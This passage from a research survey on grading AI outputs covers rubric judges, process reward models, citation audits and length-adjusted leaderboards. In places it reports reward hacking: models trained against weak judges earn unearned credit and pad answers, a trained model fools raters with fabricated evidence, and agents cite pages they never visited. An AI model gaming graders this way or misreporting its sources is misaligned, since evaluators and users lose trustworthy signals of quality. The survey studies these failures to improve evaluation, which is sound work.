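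| Answers from supplied text, free-form verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 69 points |
| Answers from supplied text, three checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 70 points |
| Answers from supplied text, ten checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 36 points |

The ten checks mostly made the judge stricter, much as general warnings made people more suspicious. One check prohibited any inference beyond what the source directly stated, but people had accepted modest inferences as faithful. A developer who tests a checklist mainly on flawed outputs won't notice that it is too strict. For example, the generated checks that passed 5.6% of correct reports would be 89% accurate on a test set in which 90% of the reports were flawed.

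Asking a model to improve the hand-written checklist made it worse. Repeated self-review added new demands until the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Of 186 checks that self-review removed, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had ever contributed to failing a correct report.

### Training against a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, using rubric scores as the reward. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

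| Judge used in training | Newly credited criteria that were wrong, medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the model was mostly learning to get credit it hadn't earned. The problem would have looked less severe in a test on a fixed set of answers. Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of the three stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria and wrongly credited 10%. Training larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, against the same judge produced a similar rise in unearned credit in medicine.

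Judges wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

The three stronger models can make the same mistakes, although their unanimous rejections matched experts' verdicts fairly well on a separate set of answers. Results on HealthBench, an outside set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support the same conclusion. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much these results would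 vary by chance.

A better judge didn't fix flaws in the rubric itself. After medical training with the strong judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they graded without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

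This is probably because of what the criteria reward. Criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant thing an answer might say. Under such a rubric, an extra sentence can earn credit if it matches a criterion and usually loses none if it doesn't, so the best strategy is to mention everything that might be in the rubric. Even a judge that applies each criterion perfectly and ignores length will then favor long answers.

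The trained model's answers contained more wrong claims, apparently because they contained more claims. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to have more wrong claims, but not a higher share of them. FActScore's formula would therefore probably also fail to detect the problem, since it measures only a share.

The verdicts without a rubric may partly reflect the prompt, which put long answers at a disadvantage. It asked for a conciseness score and told the judges that a short accurate answer should beat a longer one with several errors. These instructions don't account for the lower scores for factual correctness.

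Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, saw even more padding. They trained Qwen3-4B with judges that read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with 4.2% before training. GPT-OSS-120B was the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, so a judge's accuracy on single criteria does not protect against long answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 43% reached the limit, and a length penalty reduced that to 0.2% without lowering the quality score.

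### Reasoning steps

For math and other multi-step problems, a grader can check each step of the solution. A *process reward model* scores each step, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. Uesato and colleagues compared the two in 2022 on grade-school math. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), both methods led to about the same number of correct final answers, but feedback on steps reduced the number of solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. People marked the first step with a significant error. *AutoPRM* (2024) defines such a step as one that is wrong or that makes the right answer unreachable unless someone revises it.

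Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, did this on a much larger scale. People labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems. At ten seconds per label, that would take about 2,200 hours. To learn more from each label, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current model rated highly. Labelers stopped at the first error. Lightman and colleagues argue that, without an answer key, this takes about as much work as judging the whole solution, because a grader has to look for a mistake in either case.

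The process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. This favors short solutions. If every step gets 98%, a flawless ten-step solution scores 82% and a flawless thirty-step solution scores 55%.

Lightman and colleagues tested their process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, by generating many solutions to each problem and keeping the one with the highest score. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and math exams, the process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, which makes the comparison uneven. Scoring steps still worked better in smaller experiments where both kinds of model were trained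 on the same solutions, but the labels came from the large process reward model instead of people. The researchers never trained a model to produce solutions that score well, so their results don't show whether the advantage would persist under such training.

Researchers now often test step checkers on ProcessBench, a set of model-written math solutions in which the checker has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, the main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones:

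F1 = 2 × faulty accuracy × correct accuracy ÷ (faulty accuracy + correct accuracy)

A checker that clears 90% of correct solutions but finds the error in only 30% of faulty ones scores 45%, below the simple average of 60%, and a checker that approves everything scores zero.

Human labels are expensive, so much recent work tries to generate them automatically. A common method labels a step by how often random continuations from that point reach the right answer. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a checker trained on such labels averaged 27.7% on ProcessBench. More refined labels raised the average to 36.6%, with 51.8% on grade-school problems and 23.1% on the hardest set. These scores compare labeling methods and are little guide to how well the strongest current models could work as checkers. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State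 Propagation* (2026), a model trained with large-scale supervision of individual steps again had the best overall result.

Correct steps are harder to define outside math. *PRO-Step* (2026) examined automatic labels for a system that searches for information before it answers. The researchers' own labels matched 84% of the automatic ones in 50 examples. A stronger model's labels closely matched the automatic ones on final answers (a kappa of 0.82), but agreement was hardly better than chance on intermediate reasoning (0.12), where the label depended on whether a step added anything new and useful.

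### Correct steps with a missing case

A solution can consist entirely of correct steps and still be wrong as a whole. Take the problem "find every number x for which |x − 2| = 3", where the bars mean the distance between x and 2:

1. If x is at least 2, the equation becomes x − 2 = 3.
2. Then x = 5.
3. Since 5 is at least 2, it is a solution.

All three steps are true, but the solution leaves out numbers below 2 and so misses x = −1. A process reward model could reasonably give every step close to 100%, and the product would be close to 100% too. The omission isn't a significant error by AutoPRM's definition either, because the writer could still add the second case without revising anything. If the solution ended with "so 5 is the only solution", that step would be false, but the checker would find the error only if it noticed that a case was missing.

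Some newer tests require a checker to find more than the first error. According to *GPRM* (2026), PRMBench requires it to find every wrong step in a solution. This still covers only the written steps. To catch the missing case, a grader needs a separate question about the whole solution, such as whether the cases cover every possible x. Asgari and colleagues' judge similarly needed to be asked about missing findings.

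Checking against a known final answer also reveals the omission, since {5} doesn't match {−1, 5}. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) combined the two kinds of check for AI agents that use tools, first filtering attempts by final outcome and then using step verdicts to choose among those that remained. This improved selection for every model tested.

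## Audits of whether citations support AI answers

Judging an answer claim by claim still requires evidence for each claim. Many AI systems now search the web before answering and put citations after their sentences, so a grader could open each source to check *attribution*, meaning whether the source supports the statement it is cited for. Few people do this, so citations can work as a surface cue, and researchers have tried to automate the check.

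### How citations sway people and judges

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in the answers. Each answer came with zero, one or five links. Some participants got links that a web search had found for the answer, and others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one did. People used the mouse to check a citation on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. The experiment measured trust and didn't label answers as correct or incorrect, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers people accepted.

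On Search Arena, a website where users vote between two search-based AI systems in real conversations, answers with more citations tended to win. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked the citations in about 800 conversations and found that irrelevant citations predicted votes almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.273) as supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, so answers with many citations may have won because of other strengths.

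Experts seem harder to impress with citations. *SciArena* (2025) reported that researchers who voted on answers to scientific questions preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of these votes, adjusting for length and content. A lead of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar lead in the diversity of sources raised it by 1.8 points. Four language-model judges, which lacked the voters' access to the sources, favored diverse sources more strongly. For them, the same lead in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points.

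### Citation recall and precision

An automatic audit follows four steps:

1. A program splits the answer into statements and records which sources each one cites.
2. It fetches the cited pages and extracts their text.
3. A checker, usually a language model, reads each statement with its source and decides whether the source supports it.
4. The program combines the verdicts into a score.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the two usual scores:

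citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ statements about the world

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations jointly support all of it and none does so alone. An invented answer about a lighthouse shows how this works:

| Sentence | Pages cited | Contents of the pages | Sentence supported? | Citations that count |
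|---|---|---|---|---|
| It dates from 1871. | A, B | A gives the year, B gives no date | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It is 31 meters tall and has run automatically since 1988. | C, D | C gives the height, D the year of automation | Yes, jointly | 2 of 2 |
| It is the oldest lighthouse on the coast. | B | B calls it one of the oldest | No | 0 of 1 |
| Visitors can climb it in summer. | None | | No | |

Citations support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. Citation F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 55%. Deleting the last two sentences would raise recall to 100% and precision to 75%, but readers would learn less. Neither score depends on whether the lighthouse dates from 1871 or whether visitors can climb it, though they may well be able to.

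### From search engines to research agents

Liu and colleagues ran the first large audit with human checkers in early 2023. They put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision). YouChat had the lowest precision (63.6%) and the highest ratings for usefulness, while Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%) and the lowest usefulness ratings. Liu and colleagues suggest that Bing Chat copied closely from its sources even when the sources didn't answer the question. With only four systems, the pattern could also be coincidence.

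Newer systems still have this problem. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public systems, including *deep research agents*, which search repeatedly and write a long report. They compared every statement with every listed source, so they could tell when an answer cited the wrong page even though another listed page supported the statement. In GPT-5's research mode, 79.1% of citations supported their statement, compared with 31.4% in its ordinary web search. No listed source supported 12.5% of relevant statements in GPT-5's research mode and 97.5% in Perplexity's research mode.

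In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 queries. They checked separately whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific claim.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
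| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicks a link and sees a page on the right topic has learned little about whether the page supports the claim. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the rate at which cited pages supported the claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed just as reliable and relevant. The paper's headline drop of "42%" is the average of these two falls in percentage points.

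Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, but their scoring may explain part of it. They judge each citation separately and, unlike Liu and colleagues, give no credit to citations that support a sentence only jointly. This stricter check would pass only page A in the lighthouse answer, for a score of 20% instead of 60%. Reports that draw on more pages probably contain more sentences that combine information from several of them. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the writer meant it only for the last one.

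### Real pages, wrong sources

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger audit in *Verified Misguidance*. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, including medicine, law and personal finance, to ten models from five providers, and could evaluate 761,495 of the resulting citations. A model rated how well each citing sentence matched the cited page on a five-point scale, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as distortion. The model also classified each source by type, and Seo and colleagues scored the sources using a table of how suitable each type is for each subject. For example, a personal blog might be acceptable for cooking but not for medicine.

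Overall, 30.6% of citations distorted their source and 27.1% pointed to an unsuitable type of source. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 distorted 42.3% of its sources but chose unsuitable ones only 8.0% of the time, while a Claude Haiku model had rates of 12.3% and 30.1%. Perplexity's reasoning model distorted far fewer sources than its standard model (18.0% against 34.1%), but the two chose unsuitable ones at nearly the same rate. That fits Seo and colleagues' view that the provider's search system largely determines which pages a model cites.

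In one case, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while those from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs. A grader who looked only at the answers would have seen no difference in reliability.

Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they could retrieve only 58% of the distinct pages, and forums, which often block automated visits, were missing most often. This argument is reasonable for unsuitable sources, but it doesn't establish that the missing pages were also distorted more often.

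### How accurate the checkers are

Early automatic checkers used *natural language inference*, in which a model decides whether one text implies another. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for answers with citations, scored systems this way. For recall, the checker joins the passages a sentence cites and tests whether they imply it. For precision, it tests the passages individually. AttributionBench, a 2024 benchmark, measured how well models make such yes-or-no decisions. Onweller and colleagues report that a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached a macro-F1 of only 80%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements, so a checker can't do well by always giving the more common verdict.

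Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that a yes-or-no test of support is the wrong way to evaluate citations. A film script may support a statement about inertia, but it is a poor citation if the search also returned a physics textbook. A citation that supports half a sentence is more useful than none, but a strict test fails both. Some sentences need no citation, such as one that repeats the question or finishes a calculation. They therefore give their checker the question, the full answer and all the retrieved passages, including uncited ones.

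Xu and colleagues tested their new citation checker by having people rate citations from 1 to 5 in 1,000 answers. The checker's scores for individual statements correlated with these ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.41 for the older recall test. However, the raters' instructions covered redundancy and missing evidence as well as support, and the checker was designed around the same principles. The comparison therefore shows that the checker better predicts overall citation quality, not necessarily that it better catches unsupported claims. The underlying model also matters, since another recall measure that used GPT-4o reached 0.61.

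*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) most directly tests how accurately current models judge whether a source supports a claim. The researchers ran eight models on 624 pairs of claims and sources. The pairs came from a single report on 25 topics, in which the researchers had altered about 60% of the claims. One altered claim called the Taylor series a finite sum, although the cited textbook says it is infinite. Six models proposed the gold labels, and a person reviewed them all. The sources supported only 18.4% of the claims.

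F1 for recognizing supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences between models were within the margin of error, but the models behaved very differently. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures.

| Checker | F1 | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 18% | 14% | 68 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 47% | 2% | 51 points |

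GPT-OSS-120B erred mainly by rejecting good citations, which Leung and colleagues conclude is true of checkers in general. But GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted about 71 claims and wrongly rejected only 21, because unsupported claims were so common in this test.

These error rates make the audits hard to interpret. Onweller and colleagues' audit found that 47.7% of GPT-5.4's citations supported their claims. The true share would be about 50% if the checker had GPT-5.4-mini's error rates, and about 90% if it had GPT-OSS-120B's. Error rates measured on a deliberately altered report may not apply to ordinary ones, but an audit that doesn't publish how often its checker wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects citations leaves this much uncertainty.

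Other audits have compared their checkers with people on small samples. Venkit and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.62 on 100 support judgments. Seo and colleagues used 200 examples for each of their classifications and report a kappa of at least 0.79 for every one. In an earlier medical audit, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

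The length of the cited passage also affects the score. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into numbered chunks for models to cite. Among statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences in total, Llama 8B had a better citation F1 than the larger Llama 70B when each chunk was two sentences long (0.54 against 0.40). With four-sentence chunks, Llama 70B scored higher. A single sentence often lacks context, such as the name that "he" refers to, so the checker finds no support in it. Across the models tested, choosing the chunk length with the best citation scores barely changed how many answers were correct.

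### Four ways a citation can fail

An invented source is the easiest failure to detect because its address doesn't load, but the addresses of some real sources don't load either. Seo and colleagues found that 2.1% to 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to unreachable pages, including a US climate assessment on a government site that had since closed. Paywalls and blocks on automated visits also make some real sources look invented.

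A working link doesn't prove that the model read the page. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report that cited a Volkswagen page as the "primary source" for a set of ratings, although the agent's log showed no visit to that page. An auditor needs the log to discover this. The page might still support the claim, so the missing visit matters more for judging how the agent worked than for judging whether its answer is right.

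When the source is real but doesn't support the claim, a checker can compare the two directly. Leung and colleagues' checkers caught nearly all reversed claims and about 86% of the subtlest alterations, such as understated numbers and partial truths.

A checker given only the cited page can't detect errors in it. It would pass GopherCite's answer that Red Bull gives you wings, because the quoted slogan supports it. Finding the error requires independent sources or a checker that already knows the answer. Seo and colleagues' suitability table is a rough substitute, since official pages can be out of date and blogs can be right. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that covers every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the source's reliability. Reliability can also depend on the reader. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation,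 notes that a genuine study can support a claim but cover a population that doesn't include the person asking.

A checker can detect selective quotation only if it sees what the answer left out. Suppose a page says that a drug reduced deaths in patients over 65 but had no effect in younger ones, and the answer says only that it reduced deaths. A checker with the full page can notice the missing condition, and Seo and colleagues' scale allows for such distortions, but a checker with only the favorable sentence will pass the claim. If the answer cites one successful trial and ignores three failed ones, even a checker with the full page may miss the omission. Xu and colleagues' approach could help only if the search had returned the failed trials.

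### The cost of checking, and what graders gain

Liu and colleagues paid annotators $1 to evaluate each answer with citations, which took about four minutes. Recent audits are far too large to evaluate this way. Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 support judgments and paid annotators $25 an hour. Even at one minute per judgment, having people make them all would have cost about $33,000. Checking Seo and colleagues' 761,495 citations at the same speed would have taken one person more than six years of full-time work.

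An automatic audit has to fetch the cited pages and make one model call per judgment. A more expensive checker may not be worth it. In Leung and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B, and its lead on factual support could have been due to chance. A sensible compromise is to have people check a sample of both accepted and rejected citations, which gives the error rates needed to correct the automatic total.

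Using a checker's verdicts as a training reward is riskier than using them in an audit. Leung and colleagues warn that a lenient checker would reward bad citations, while a checker that rejects many good citations could teach a model to hedge or cite less. They did not train a model to test either prediction.

None of these audits tested whether showing graders the check results improved their verdicts. The closest evidence is Jain and colleagues' experiment, in which less practiced raters benefited from search results with quotes but followed an AI's verdicts even when the verdicts were wrong. A green "supported" mark next to a sentence is also an AI verdict, and graders could easily read it as "true". Showing them the passage that the checker relied on would probably be safer. To test this, an experiment would have to compare graders who see the marks with graders who see only the passages,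 and include true claims that the checker rejects and false claims that it passes.

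## Statistical adjustment of comparison results for length and style

A developer who already has thousands of verdicts can use a regression to estimate how much length or formatting affected them, then remove that effect from each model's win rate. This doesn't change the answers, so it can't damage their content, whereas a program that strips formatting before grading might. It also needs no new verdicts, so it adds almost no expense.

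### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions of the kind people give a chatbot. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each of a model's answers with a baseline answer, also by GPT-4 Turbo, and returns the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Models could raise it just by writing more, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a correction for length. Their regression predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

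P(judge prefers the model's answer) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50%.

- The model term is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- The length term is φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of the differences). The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two count as 0.96, and no difference counts as more than 1.
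- The instruction term is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline, multiplied by a number for how much that difficulty changes this model's chances.

The adjustment takes four steps:

1. Estimate each instruction's difficulty from the results of all the models together.
2. For each model separately, find the remaining coefficients that best predict the judge's 805 preferences.
3. Set the difference in length to zero, which removes the length term, and recalculate the probability for each instruction.
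4. Average these probabilities to get the adjusted win rate.

The result estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose φ is 0.6 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46. If the two answers are equally good, the other terms are zero, and the probability that the judge prefers the longer answer is logistic(0.46), or about 61%. Without the length term, the probability is logistic(0), or 50%. The table also includes a slightly better model, with a model term of 0.3.

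| Invented comparison | Raw win rate | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality, longer answer | 61% | 50% |
| Equal quality, shorter answer | 39% | 50% |
| Better model, longer answer | 68% | 57% |
| Better model, shorter answer | 46% | 57% |

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These are results for four of the six models:

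| Model | Raw win rate, concise and detailed | Adjusted win rate, concise and detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%, 23.2% | 21.6%, 33.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4%, 12.8% | 15.8%, 22.0% |

The adjustment worked well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For the older GPT-4, the gap between the two prompts shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues report a large improvement overall because they measure the variation relative to each model's average score, which the adjustment raised for most of these models. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be brief may leave out something useful, but this can't be measured without gold labels.

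The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). On AlpacaEval's own leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most, which would make sense if their developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

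### Style control on leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now simply Arena, ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and predicts votes from the difference. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that started the site, added a style term:

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + style term)

The style term covers length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, then put the results on a common scale. Twenty extra tokens therefore matter much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

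Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the formatting features. With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024) applied the same four controls to Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts for which GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised its unadjusted score from 44.5 to 53.5. After adjustment, the model scored slightly lower with that instruction than without it (39.8 against 41.7).

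Current leaderboards adjust for more than length and style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and how long each answer took to load. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more corrections, added in May 2026 for votes that interrupt an ordinary chat. In those votes, people favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. The regression now includes a term for each effect.

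Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The style-controlled version was the default for text in October 2026, according to *Chatbot Arena*, a page on the independent tracking site LLM Reference. For search, Arena switched the default to the unadjusted ranking in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. Coefficients estimated on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

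### When lengths don't overlap

To separate the effect of length from the effect of quality, the regression needs a model's answers to vary in length relative to the baseline's. Suppose a model always writes much more than the baseline, with every difference at least two standard deviations above zero. The tanh function turns all of these differences into values between 0.96 and 1, so the length term is practically constant, just like the model term. Two opposite explanations then fit the verdicts almost equally well:

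| Explanation | Model term | φ | Predicted raw win rate | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge only likes the length | 0 | 0.5 | About 62% | 50% |
| The model is better | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 62% |

It is impossible to tell from the data which adjusted figure is right. Dubois and colleagues add a weak penalty on large values of φ, which in such a case would favor the second explanation and leave any length bias in the score. A developer can check for this problem by counting how often the model's answer was shorter than the baseline's or about the same length.

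A dishonest developer could exploit the lack of overlap. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to short length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. Adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% without the penalty on φ and to 12.2% with it, so the penalty reduced the gain from cheating but didn't remove it.

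A simpler correction did worse. It averages the win rate on questions where the model's answer is longer with the win rate on questions where it is shorter, weighting both groups equally. If one group is tiny, half the score depends on a few answers. The same attack raised this score by 40.8 points.

Arena's method is less exposed to this problem because it estimates one length coefficient for all models, so the adjustment for a model that always writes at length can rely on data from models whose response lengths vary more. But the method assumes that length and formatting help every model equally, and Li and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt this. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to use more Markdown barely changed its raw score (44.9, compared with 44.5 for the ordinary version) but lowered its adjusted score from 41.7 to 34.9, probably because the regression deducted a typical bonus for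 formatting that this model had never received. Li and colleagues conclude that changing length or Markdown can't game the adjusted scores, but they tested only prompts that ask for a different style. Training a model to maximize an adjusted score might exploit other weaknesses.

### Length that comes from completeness

Longer answers sometimes win because they contain more of what the reader needs. One model's longer answers might add a necessary warning, while another's might repeat themselves to a judge that favors length. If both models had the same answer lengths and verdicts, the regression would make the same deduction from both, even though the deduction is correct only for the repetitive answers.

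LMSYS and Scale AI both acknowledge the problem. LMSYS gives the example that a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It planned randomized trials, which could separate the effect of length from that of quality by varying length while holding the content fixed. Scale AI found that answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, but these figures combine the appeal of length with any real advantage of the longer answers.

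Loading time raises the same difficulty. People in Scale AI's comparisons tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd to 7th place. But extended thinking takes time and did improve answers to harder questions, so the adjustment may have partly penalized the model for better answers.

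The adjusted win rate is meant to estimate only which model the judge would prefer if the answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues list this as an assumption of their method. Someone who wants to know which model people prefer as it normally writes can use the unadjusted ranking, which is a good reason to publish both. A developer who wants to reward completeness can also measure it directly with a rubric, although rubrics are also biased towards long answers.

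### Cues missing from the regression

A regression can correct only for features that someone has measured. If a missing feature tends to accompany a measured one, the measured feature's coefficient is also misleading. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Any feature missing from the full regression could distort its coefficients in the same way.

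In 2025, Arena tested adding emoji counts and tone to LMSYS's four features. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each model's tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

The natural reply to this objection is to control for more features, and LMArena has released its ranking code so that others can try their own. But some cues are hard to count, such as the fabricated evidence and consistent arguments that the trained model used to fool raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Each added feature may also be linked to quality, so controlling for more of them increases the risk of removing real merit along with the bias.

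### Agreement with votes and correctness

Developers usually judge these adjustments by how well the new ranking matches human votes. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena only a "silver standard" and note that its users may respond to surface features more than to factual accuracy. They compared their ranking with unadjusted votes, and LMSYS later found that Arena's voters favored longer answers. The rise in correlation to 0.98 therefore suggests that, before adjustment, the judge favored length more than the voters did, but it doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is free of length bias.

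The high correlation also depended on which models were compared. Li and colleagues found that, for 20 leading models, length-controlled AlpacaEval had a rank correlation of 0.92 with Arena's English ranking and 0.88 with its style-controlled ranking on hard prompts. Applying style control to Arena-Hard raised its correlation with the second ranking from 0.95 to 0.99. This is encouraging evidence that the judge and the voters agree once both sets of results have the same correction, but they could still both be swayed by something outside the four features.

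None of these tests used gold labels for correctness, so they can't show whether graders became better or worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of model quality. If a judge can't tell which of two equally long answers is right, the adjusted win rate will be as uninformative about correctness as the raw one.

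The adjustment corrects averages but doesn't change individual verdicts. If a judge picked a long wrong answer over a short correct one, the wrong answer is still recorded as the winner, and a reward model trained on that verdict would still learn the mistake. Removing the effect of length from a training reward therefore requires other methods. In defense of the adjustment, many of AlpacaEval's instructions have no single correct answer, and AlpacaEval's developers present it as a measure of preference.

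### Bias-bounded evaluation

A newer method adjusts a judge's scores according to how much they change when only the presentation changes. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, measure the effect of formatting directly instead of inferring it from past verdicts:

1. The judge scores a batch of answers.
2. A language model reformats an answer while keeping its content, and the judge scores the new version. Repeating this gives the typical size of the change, which is the judge's *sensitivity*.
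3. A program moves every score towards a common center until the remaining sensitivity is small enough.
4. The program adds a little random noise.

The developer chooses a tolerance and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. The shrinking has to satisfy this condition:

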